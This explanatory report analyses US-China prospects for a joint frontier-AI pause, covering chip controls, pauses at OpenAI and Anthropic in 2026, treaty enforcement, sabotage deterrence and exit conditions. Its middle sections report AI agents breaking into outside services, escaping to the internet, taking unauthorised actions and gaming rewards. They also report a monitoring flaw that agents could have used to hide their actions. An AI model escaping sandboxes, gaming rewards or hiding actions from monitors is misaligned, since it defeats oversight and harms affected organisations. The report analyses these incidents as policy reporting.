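Xi talks about safety more than Trump does, but he has not asked for a slowdown at these meetings. In September he said AI should be developed "for good" and stay "under human control", according to Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*. In May, Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance together. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting includes no proposal to limit or pause training.

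Beijing has reason to be wary of limits on AI because Chinese models usually trail American ones by several months, and a freeze would hold China in second place. China already makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons. Global Times, a state newspaper, wrote after the Shenzhen summit that three-way nuclear negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal was so much smaller than the American and Russian ones. The Soviet Union likewise suspected in 1946 that the Baruch Plan would keep it behind the United States.

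Chinese officials have taken the danger of self-copying AI seriously since at least September 2024, when a national standards committee published the first edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. Its list of future risks included an AI that gathers outside resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from humans. The framework was guidance, not law, and it did not propose to stop training.

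Chinese scholars have also argued that this kind of risk could override the rivalry, in an essay published by Fudan University, where computer scientists ran some of the first self-replication tests. They wrote that no country can remain immune and called preventing AI risks a key topic for talks with the United States. But this is a university's view, and Beijing has not made an offer based on it.

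### Chips on the bargaining table

The United States uses chip controls to slow China without slowing itself. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, is the most advanced one that Chinese companies can buy with a licence. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in data centres outside China, where they had been able to rent computing power.

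The new rule deals with a problem that any treaty based on chips would face. A company in China can use a chip in another country over the internet, so an inspector can know where a chip is without knowing who is using it. A treaty would need to cover data centres' customers as well as the buildings.

China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and on 17 November Beijing threatened countermeasures. It has powerful ones available because China supplies much of the world's rare earths and other minerals that electronics makers need. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes how, in the months before the May summit, Washington had eased controls on chips such as the H200 and Beijing had suspended its controls on rare earths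 and critical minerals until November 2026. The wider trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027.

This bargaining has kept the two countries out of an economic conflict, but it could make an AI agreement harder to reach. Access to chips is one of the few rewards Washington could offer China for accepting inspectors, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty relies on it. If Washington trades that access for minerals instead, it will have less to offer later.

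Access to American chips may be losing its value as a reward. Bessent said China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. Trump similarly said that if America did not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves".

Lifting the controls would carry its own risk, because extra chips would help China catch up faster if it cheated. Washington could reduce that risk by selling chips only to sites that inspectors can visit. Without that condition, more chip sales would make a pause harder to police.

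American politics makes any offer less believable. KJZZ reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent has been more hawkish. The split became more obvious in November after a spying scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, who resigned. Bessent played down the differences, but Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks officials in Beijing blame them for the latest curbs. "Trump is Xi's best option," she says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

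The accusation that Chinese developers have distilled American models adds to the mistrust. If American officials believe that China's progress depends on copying, they may think that stronger protections for American models would do more than a treaty. Beijing may see the accusation as another excuse for restrictions. Distillation can also continue after both countries have stopped their largest training runs, so an agreement to pause that did not mention it would leave the two sides arguing about whether it counted as cheating.

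### Is China in the same race?

Trump said on 20 November, "Whoever wins SI wins." In the New York Times in August 2025, however, Selina Xu and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, argued that American companies were fixated on superhuman AI while China concentrated on putting existing AI to use.

Official Chinese policy gives this view some support. The "AI Plus" plan, which the government published the same month, aims for more than 90% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030 but sets no date for superintelligence. Some Chinese companies do want to build it, though. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his goal is artificial general intelligence, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a conference in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence.

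If Schmidt and Xu are right, Beijing would give up less by promising not to build superintelligence, and would gain less by cheating. But it would also see less danger in the race, and so have less reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Washington would want to verify the promise even if Beijing meant it, because a country with capable models, skilled engineers and a growing supply of chips could change its mind and pursue superintelligence later.

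### What comes next

The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). A written version of the military promise, or a definition of an AI incident, would go further than anything they have published.

A new Congress takes office in January, after Republican losses in the midterm elections. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, expects Democrats to press for stricter chip controls. Some Democrats, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, also want a pause. She wrote in November that a pause and a ban on superintelligence "can't wait until 2027". A joint pause would need Beijing's consent, which tighter chip controls would make harder to get.

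## What happened when AI companies paused in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted or delayed some of their AI development twice in the second half of 2026. The interruptions were short, and neither company waited for a rival to agree to stop too. Competition therefore did not prevent two leading companies from pausing to fix their own problems, but this is only weak evidence that two rival countries could pause for years.

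| Company | What stopped | For how long | Trigger | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | The attack on Hugging Face | The largest run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Cybersecurity tests and some higher-risk training | Several weeks for the training | Break-ins during tests | Most work had resumed by 31 August |
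| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model reached the internet | Work resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to the company | Training is due to start in January |

### OpenAI stops twice

OpenAI first paused training after the July attack, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face and four other services (Fortune, 2026). On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and software rewards it for doing well. OpenAI used the time to strengthen the isolated environments where models train and to monitor more of what they do.

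Smaller training runs then continued under stricter controls. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company held back its largest run until 28 August, and a few days later it was still delaying some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI had also slowed work on GPT-6 Astra, its next model, because of what Astra might be able to do in a cyberattack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's own safety rules required this. By September OpenAI considered Astra safe enough to release. In one set of tests, it gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself. They do not show how much the pause contributed, because the two models differ in other ways.

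Two weeks of repairs were not enough. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents look for other ways out. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without internet access.

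OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Shelving a product gives up revenue, so it is better evidence of restraint than a brief halt in training, although OpenAI could still sell the original Astra.

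### Anthropic drops a pledge, then pauses anyway

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Companies face the same problem as the two countries in the payoff table.

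Anthropic paused some work in the summer of 2026. It had disclosed break-ins by its own models on 30 July, and a few days later Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet in another test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the response. The company stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests. It also suspended higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. By 31 August the tests and most of the training had resumed, but some environments still awaited manual review.

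Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune, called Anthropic the second of the leading AI labs to reveal such a pause, though it was not clearly following OpenAI. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a similar pause. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed its own pause. Since that pause followed the July incidents and lasted several weeks, Anthropic may well have already paused when it said its guardrails were enough.

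Earlier in the year, Anthropic had also interrupted training for reasons that had little to do with rivals. In February, it discarded three days of training on one model, which had learned to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them.

Flawed training environments can make models dangerous as well as unreliable. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible, and in simulations that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems to get a better score. Pausing to repair flawed environments therefore gives a company a safer model and probably a better product, so it is easier to justify to shareholders than a pause that mainly benefits the public.

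The November delay went further, because Anthropic was not responding to an incident. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, and had paused the general release of new frontier models. Smaller research projects continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

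Outsiders have little way to check this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic also released updated models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. But the post acknowledges that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its October filing for investors, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real, though nobody can confirm its length.

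### What the companies asked for

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signers included Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The letter later reached 1,324 signatures.

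Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories wanted a way to verify that a slowdown was happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. They were not yet asking anyone to slow down. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company but placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future", in a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

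That week, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summed up the industry's view that no single lab could risk slowing down alone. The pauses disclosed in August show that this view was too strong for pauses of a few weeks, but they don't contradict it for longer ones.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies had to slow down now, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to be worth studying for these risks. He wrote that with today's models, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

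Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would first give independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, but said pacing did not mean halting training.

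According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis expressed support, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

Other critics disagreed about what was wrong with the plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown that applied to everyone could help the leader keep its place. By contrast, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that the legislation Amodei later called for would give regulators too much power and favour companies that could afford large legal teams, according to Freedom Bunker's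 *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

### Slowing down while holding China back

Amodei wants the United States to slow down without letting China catch up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports limits on China's access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and stronger measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation. He wrote that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so they have room to slow down, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. In November he backed three bills in Congress to tighten the controls.

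If China has fewer chips, the United States can slow down on its own for longer without being overtaken. But restricting China's access to chips also makes a joint pause harder to negotiate, because Beijing would be agreeing to stop with a rival that was openly trying to keep it behind. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the restrictions, since Chinese companies compete with it. In its paper on the US-China race, Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient for frontier models and says Chinese labs are not far behind in model quality.

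Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it, and he asks how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination. If such an advantage matters less than Amodei fears, the United States could safely slow down more than Amodei proposes.

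### How much time would a waiting period buy?

By the end of November, Amodei had added specific waiting periods to his plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He instead proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety research.

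The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks AI development should stop altogether. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate and assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models would be enough to reach a critical level of ability. The most that the waiting periods could then add is:

- 6 × 14 days = 84 days, or about 12 weeks
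- 6 × 60 days = 360 days, or about a year
- 6 × 90 days = 540 days, or about 18 months

The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited. Anthropic's trial would therefore achieve little by Amodei's standard of an extra year or two. The proposed law might come close to that standard, but only if every company near the frontier had to obey it.

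### From companies to countries

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would use up nearly half of it. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and six weeks is only about a fifth of that. The more immediate pressure on Anthropic therefore came from other American companies. Google, for example, released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. A US law could remove that pressure by slowing all American developers together, but the competition with China would remain.

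Competition with China is the harder problem. The five-year pause proposed by the AI Futures Project would last more than eight times as long as the average Chinese lag behind the United States. The longest delay Anthropic has described was much shorter. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Anthropic had already built the model and was delaying only its release.

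OpenAI and Anthropic were also at or near the front when they paused. That fits Anthropic's February policy, which allows for a pause when the company has a significant lead. A company in second place might behave differently, and a joint pause would mean China stopping while behind. Both companies are American, so their pauses are not direct evidence of what a Chinese developer would do.

The company pauses also required no trust, because each company fixed its own systems and decided for itself when to restart. In a joint pause, it would matter a great deal whether a rival was cheating. OpenAI published its account of the September repairs on 23 October, more than three weeks after training had resumed. If Beijing had agreed to pause for as long as OpenAI did, and had relied on that announcement, it would have stayed paused more than three weeks longer than OpenAI.

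Independent evaluators could report a restart sooner, but their access is still limited. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, found flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz writes that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. If American companies hesitate to give full access to American nonprofits they invited in, they will be much more reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors.

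The two companies showed that they could stop and restart large training projects without lasting damage to their position. Most of these pauses had a practical purpose, which helped. OpenAI's engineers, for example, could restart in October once they had closed the escape routes their agents had found. A pause of several years would end only after advances in safety research that nobody can schedule, and the United States and China might disagree about whether those advances had happened.

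## How would a joint pause be enforced, and how would it end?

The United States and China would have to enforce a joint pause on each other, because no outside body could make either of them comply. The most detailed draft treaty gives each country a veto over inspections and penalties, and allows force as a last resort. Ending a pause could be as hard as enforcing it, since the two governments would first have to agree on which danger they had paused to avoid.

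### Who has to join

A short pause might need only the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. A five-year pause would therefore need many more countries to join.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty encourages other countries to join by letting members buy AI chips. But new members would have little say, because the United States and China would be the only initial members of an Executive Council that acts by consensus and can amend the treaty without a vote of the other members. Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the rules can change quickly. A country like India or France might not want to accept inspections under rules that the United States and China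 could rewrite without its consent.

Scher and colleagues expect governments to approach such a treaty in stages. Early on, Washington and Beijing would set up secure communication channels, tell each other where their data centres are, and give notice of large training runs. The incident channel the two governments agreed to in September 2026 is an early step of this kind, but neither has promised to give notice of its training runs.

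### What counts as a breach

Under the draft, if anyone trains a model above the legal limit without permission, the other members may assume that the aim is superintelligence, which avoids arguments about motive. A government that discovers such a training run on its own territory must stop it and report it.

If one member suspects another of a violation, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The accuser can then ask for a challenge inspection. Once the council approves it, the accused must let inspectors in within 24 hours.

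Enforcement is weakest where it needs the council's approval. The draft borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the council would have to agree unanimously to start one, whereas under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. China and the United States, unlike other members, could therefore each block inspections on their own territory. Each could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty, and so avoid penalties such as sanctions or an order to give up chips.

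Under what the draft calls Protective Actions, a member with credible evidence of a forbidden project may sabotage it with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. Except in an emergency, the member must first try measures such as sanctions. It must publish its reasons and stop when the danger has passed, and the other members promise not to retaliate. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise after an attack on its own territory.

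Using force against countries that never joined the treaty would also be legally doubtful. A treaty cannot bind a country without its consent, and lawyers disagree about whether self-defence permits an attack on a threat that is still developing.

### Is everything ready except the politicians?

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that the two countries could verify a slowdown without new technology by stationing inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could visit offices and data centres, question employees, and read code, internal messages and records of what the chips were doing. Choussat and Khoja say that most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so much of the evidence already exists. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, suggested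 the idea.

Inspectors with this much access could enforce more than a limit on training. For example, they could check how long AI agents work without supervision or whether AI is designing its own successors. Governments could then slow the most dangerous work and let the rest continue.

The argument is fairly convincing for known companies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also found that most of the methods governments could use right away rely on people. But inspectors who depend on a company's records would share its blind spots, such as the monitoring flaw that outside evaluators found at OpenAI.

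The argument is weaker for secret sites. Choussat and Khoja think the two governments could confidently count the world's chips by auditing the companies that make them, then compare the total with the chips at known sites. But sales records only identify a chip's first buyer, so they wouldn't show where smuggled chips ended up. By Scher and colleagues' estimates, smugglers have already brought enough H100s into China to fill at least ten data centres of the smallest size that intelligence agencies can probably find.

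Inspectors would also learn a rival's secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that spies can already steal most of them. That may be true of research ideas, but a treaty would still have to keep inspectors away from the model weights.

A crude pause is technically possible now, if both governments are frightened enough to let each other inspect their companies. With better tools for checking compliance without exposing secrets, more governments might be willing to try one.

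### Threatening sabotage

Choussat and Khoja propose sabotage as the fallback if either country refuses to admit inspectors. *Superintelligence Strategy* had already proposed a version of this called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford summarises the theory that countries would sabotage any rival that raced towards superintelligence, and that this threat would deter them all from racing. An attacker might start by secretly corrupting a training run and end by destroying the data centre.

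Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a country that suffers a first strike can hit back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple formula for how valuable the prize must be before a first strike is worth the risk:

prize needed = (upfront cost + chance of failure × damage from retaliation) ÷ chance of success

Suppose a first strike has an upfront cost of 1 point and retaliation would do 100 points of damage. If the strike has a 90% chance of destroying the enemy's weapons, a prize of about 12 points is enough to justify it. If the chance is only 10%, the prize has to be 910 points. Attacking a country that can reliably retaliate is therefore very hard to justify.

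The paper assumes that nobody could retaliate against a country that had built a superintelligence and kept control of it. A threat would have to stop the project before it was finished, so rivals would need to know when to act.

Hendrycks has suggested sabotaging a rival's project when thousands of AIs are doing fully automated AI research. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is very late and that companies will get there gradually, with no obvious moment to attack. It also argues that the plan is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspectors, but without inspectors a country cannot tell when to carry out the threat. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at things outsiders can see, such as advanced chip factories or very large data centres.

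Sabotage may also achieve too little. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to the last undamaged copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. In the war games MIRI describes, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but did not stop them.

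An airstrike would destroy the chips in a data centre but not copies of the weights stored elsewhere. The attacker would mainly gain the time the violator needed to replace the hardware. The fastest any frontier data centre has been built is about four months, according to Finke. Replacement would take longer if the treaty also kept the violator from getting new chips.

Companies need strong security to stop thieves from copying a model and to stop the model from copying itself and escaping. But Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that mutual sabotage works only if security is weak enough for rival governments to see what is happening and interfere. Security strong enough to stop Chinese spies from stealing a model's weights would probably keep out Chinese saboteurs too.

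Sabotage could also lead to war. Barnett and Scher note that most past sabotage took place in wartime, and that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would already make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that this form of deterrence can work only if leaders on both sides believe in it, and that otherwise one of them may mistake limited sabotage for the start of something bigger. The United States has not even settled how it would respond to the theft of an American model, which *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls a significant gap.

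Some researchers at RAND, an American think tank, have called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression and that stopping it is self-defence. *Against racing to AGI* also concedes that an unrestrained race would increase the risk of escalation. These are good answers to the moral objection, but they don't help a government know when to strike or what a strike would achieve. Sabotage is more useful as a backup to a treaty, because it would then have an agreed limit to enforce and inspectors to check that both sides kept to it.

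### A breach in month 12

Suppose both countries pause and China secretly breaks the agreement. The example rests on four assumptions:

- China starts seven months behind, its average gap in recent years.
- It needs four months to set up a secret data centre.
- The secret project then advances half as fast as the leading American companies did before the pause.
- American intelligence notices the site at the end of month 12.

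By then the project has been running for eight months and has made four months' worth of progress. It will need another six months to make the remaining three months' worth, after which it will pass the best model that existed when the pause began.

| Step | Time it takes | Day | Days left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States notices the site | | 0 | 183 |
| It gathers enough evidence to complain | 30 days (assumed) | 30 | 153 |
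| China has to explain | 5 days (draft treaty) | 35 | 148 |
| The council decides on an inspection | 7 days (assumed) | 42 | 141 |
| Inspectors get in | 24 hours (draft treaty) | 43 | 140 |
| They work out what the site has trained | 14 days (assumed) | 57 | 126 |

If China stops on day 57, the United States has caught the breach with four months to spare, but China keeps most of what it gained. It is now about two months behind instead of seven, and nobody can prove that it has deleted the new weights. Taking away the chips would be a better remedy because inspectors can check that they are gone.

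China would more likely veto the inspection on day 42. The United States could then restart its own training. If restarting took two months, training would be running again by day 102, with 81 days left. In Gan's model, the threat of a restart deters cheating. The draft does not list a restart among its penalties, and its supporters regard a renewed race as a catastrophe in itself. General treaty law, however, lets a country suspend an agreement that the other side has seriously broken. The United States could also attack the site, which might gain it another four months or more but would risk war.

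The result depends mostly on how fast the secret project works. At three-quarters of the earlier American pace, it would be only about 41 days from passing the frontier when the United States noticed it, and inspectors would arrive on day 43. At the full American pace, it would have passed the frontier in month 11, before anyone noticed. If China had stolen the best American model, the project would start at the frontier, and its first real improvement would put it ahead.

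China would get even less warning if the United States cheated. American companies are already at the frontier, so any secret progress would take them past it. China would have to rely on finding the secret site early, or on the United States needing a long time to turn a small lead into a decisive one.

### When a copy escapes

The draft's rules on disputes and force are aimed at a government or group running a forbidden project. An escaped AI system may have no one running it, and it could spread without any new training. Governments would need separate rules for escaped systems, and the rules on nuclear accidents are a more useful precedent than those on nuclear cheating. Within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments adopted two conventions. One requires a country to notify others of an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other helps countries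 request and offer assistance.

An AI agreement could start with a similar duty to notify. It should apply when a government has good reason to suspect that a model is installing copies of itself outside anyone's control. Getting proof could take days, and the copies would keep spreading. Both the developer's government and the victim's should have to report, since either might find out first. A country that promptly reported an accident should face no penalty for the escape, but hiding one should count as a breach. Otherwise governments would have a reason to keep quiet.

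Governments would then have to help each other trace the copies. The developer would preserve its records and send engineers who understood the model. Victims would share the network addresses, commands and files they had found. Investigators would also need to describe how the system behaved, in case its weights had changed. They would have to be more careful with details of the security flaw it was using, because a rival could exploit it too. Governments could share signs of infection at once and withhold those details for a few days while the software's maker fixed the flaw.

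Each government would have to remove the copies on its own territory, which may require legal power to clean privately owned devices. There is some precedent. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI, working with French police, had deleted Chinese spyware from about 4,200 American computers under court orders. Countries with fewer engineers would need help, including those outside the treaty. If a government refused to act, others could block traffic from the infected networks, but bombing a data centre would not remove copies from thousands of household devices.

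None of this would require people to delete open-weight models they had downloaded legally. The duties would cover copies that were spreading by themselves.

An escape could still end the pause. If the escaped system carried the weights of a leading American model, anyone who captured a copy would have the model too, including countries that had never joined the treaty. The treaty should therefore require emergency talks before any member used an escape as a reason to restart training.

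### Deciding when it is safe to stop

Few people have thought about how a pause should end. Finke reviewed comparable treaties in a July 2026 workshop paper and found that none of them specified what success would look like. The treaties mostly set rules for a country that wanted to leave early.

He argues that the exit should depend on the danger the members want to avoid. He discusses three, with a possible test for each:

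- **Misuse**, such as engineering a pandemic. Governments could ease the limits once testers were unable to make a powerful model give harmful help. In one trial, testers spent 3,000 hours on a model and none of them defeated its safeguards in all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.
- **Rogue AI.** Governments could wait until researchers can explain a powerful model's outputs by listing all the concepts it uses. Nobody has turned this goal into a precise test.
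- **Social disruption**, such as mass unemployment. Each government could have to submit a plan for coping with advanced AI. This would be easy to check, but a government could submit a bad plan.

Two countries could therefore agree to pause and still disagree about when to stop. If Washington worried mainly about terrorists and Beijing about losing control of AI, better safeguards against misuse might satisfy Washington but not Beijing.

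Finke also grades seven types of exit from a pause. The criteria include accuracy (whether the exit condition shows if the danger has fallen) and sovereignty (whether governments keep control of their own decisions).

| Type of exit | Accuracy | Easy to verify | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed end date | Low | High | Medium | High |
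| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be set later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, and some are debatable. For example, a period without incidents may only show that today's models are safe. Finke also points out that a country that wanted to prolong the pause could cause an incident on purpose.

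He recommends combining several types. The pause would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering all three dangers. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the pause by two years or let it end. Scher and colleagues want their treaty to last as long as necessary, possibly for decades. They would wait for years of success in making AI safe and for experts to agree that the methods work.

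The two plans also treat deadlock differently. Under Finke's plan, the pause ends unless the members agree to extend it, which favours the country that wants to race. Under the draft treaty, the limits stay unless both the United States and China agree to raise them, which favours the country that wants to wait.

A fixed end date would give everyone time to prepare for a new race. If computing power kept doubling every six months, as in Gan's model, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years. Lifting all the limits at once could then cause a much bigger jump in AI than the one the pause had prevented. The draft would let the council cap chip production, and Finke proposes raising the training limit in steps. Governments could test the models from each step before allowing the next.

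A member might also want to leave early. The United States, for example, left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002, citing the threat of missiles from terrorists and "rogue states". Finke suggests four months' notice, based on how quickly a country outside the agreement could build a frontier data centre.

Scher and colleagues would make leaving much harder. A departing country would give 12 months' notice and, under the supervision of the remaining council members, remove or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. If the United States left, Chinese officials would oversee the dismantling of its AI industry. An American president is unlikely to allow that, so a country that wanted to leave would probably break the treaty instead. As a stronger safeguard, Scher and colleagues mention switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's chips.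 But hackers would have strong reasons to attack those switches, and an escaped AI system might too.

Finke suggests that governments could avoid the problem of how to end a pause by banning particular abilities, such as self-replication, instead of limiting computing power. The ban would need no end date because it would cover only the dangerous abilities. But inspectors would need tests that developers could not cheat, and Finke acknowledges that no such tests exist yet.
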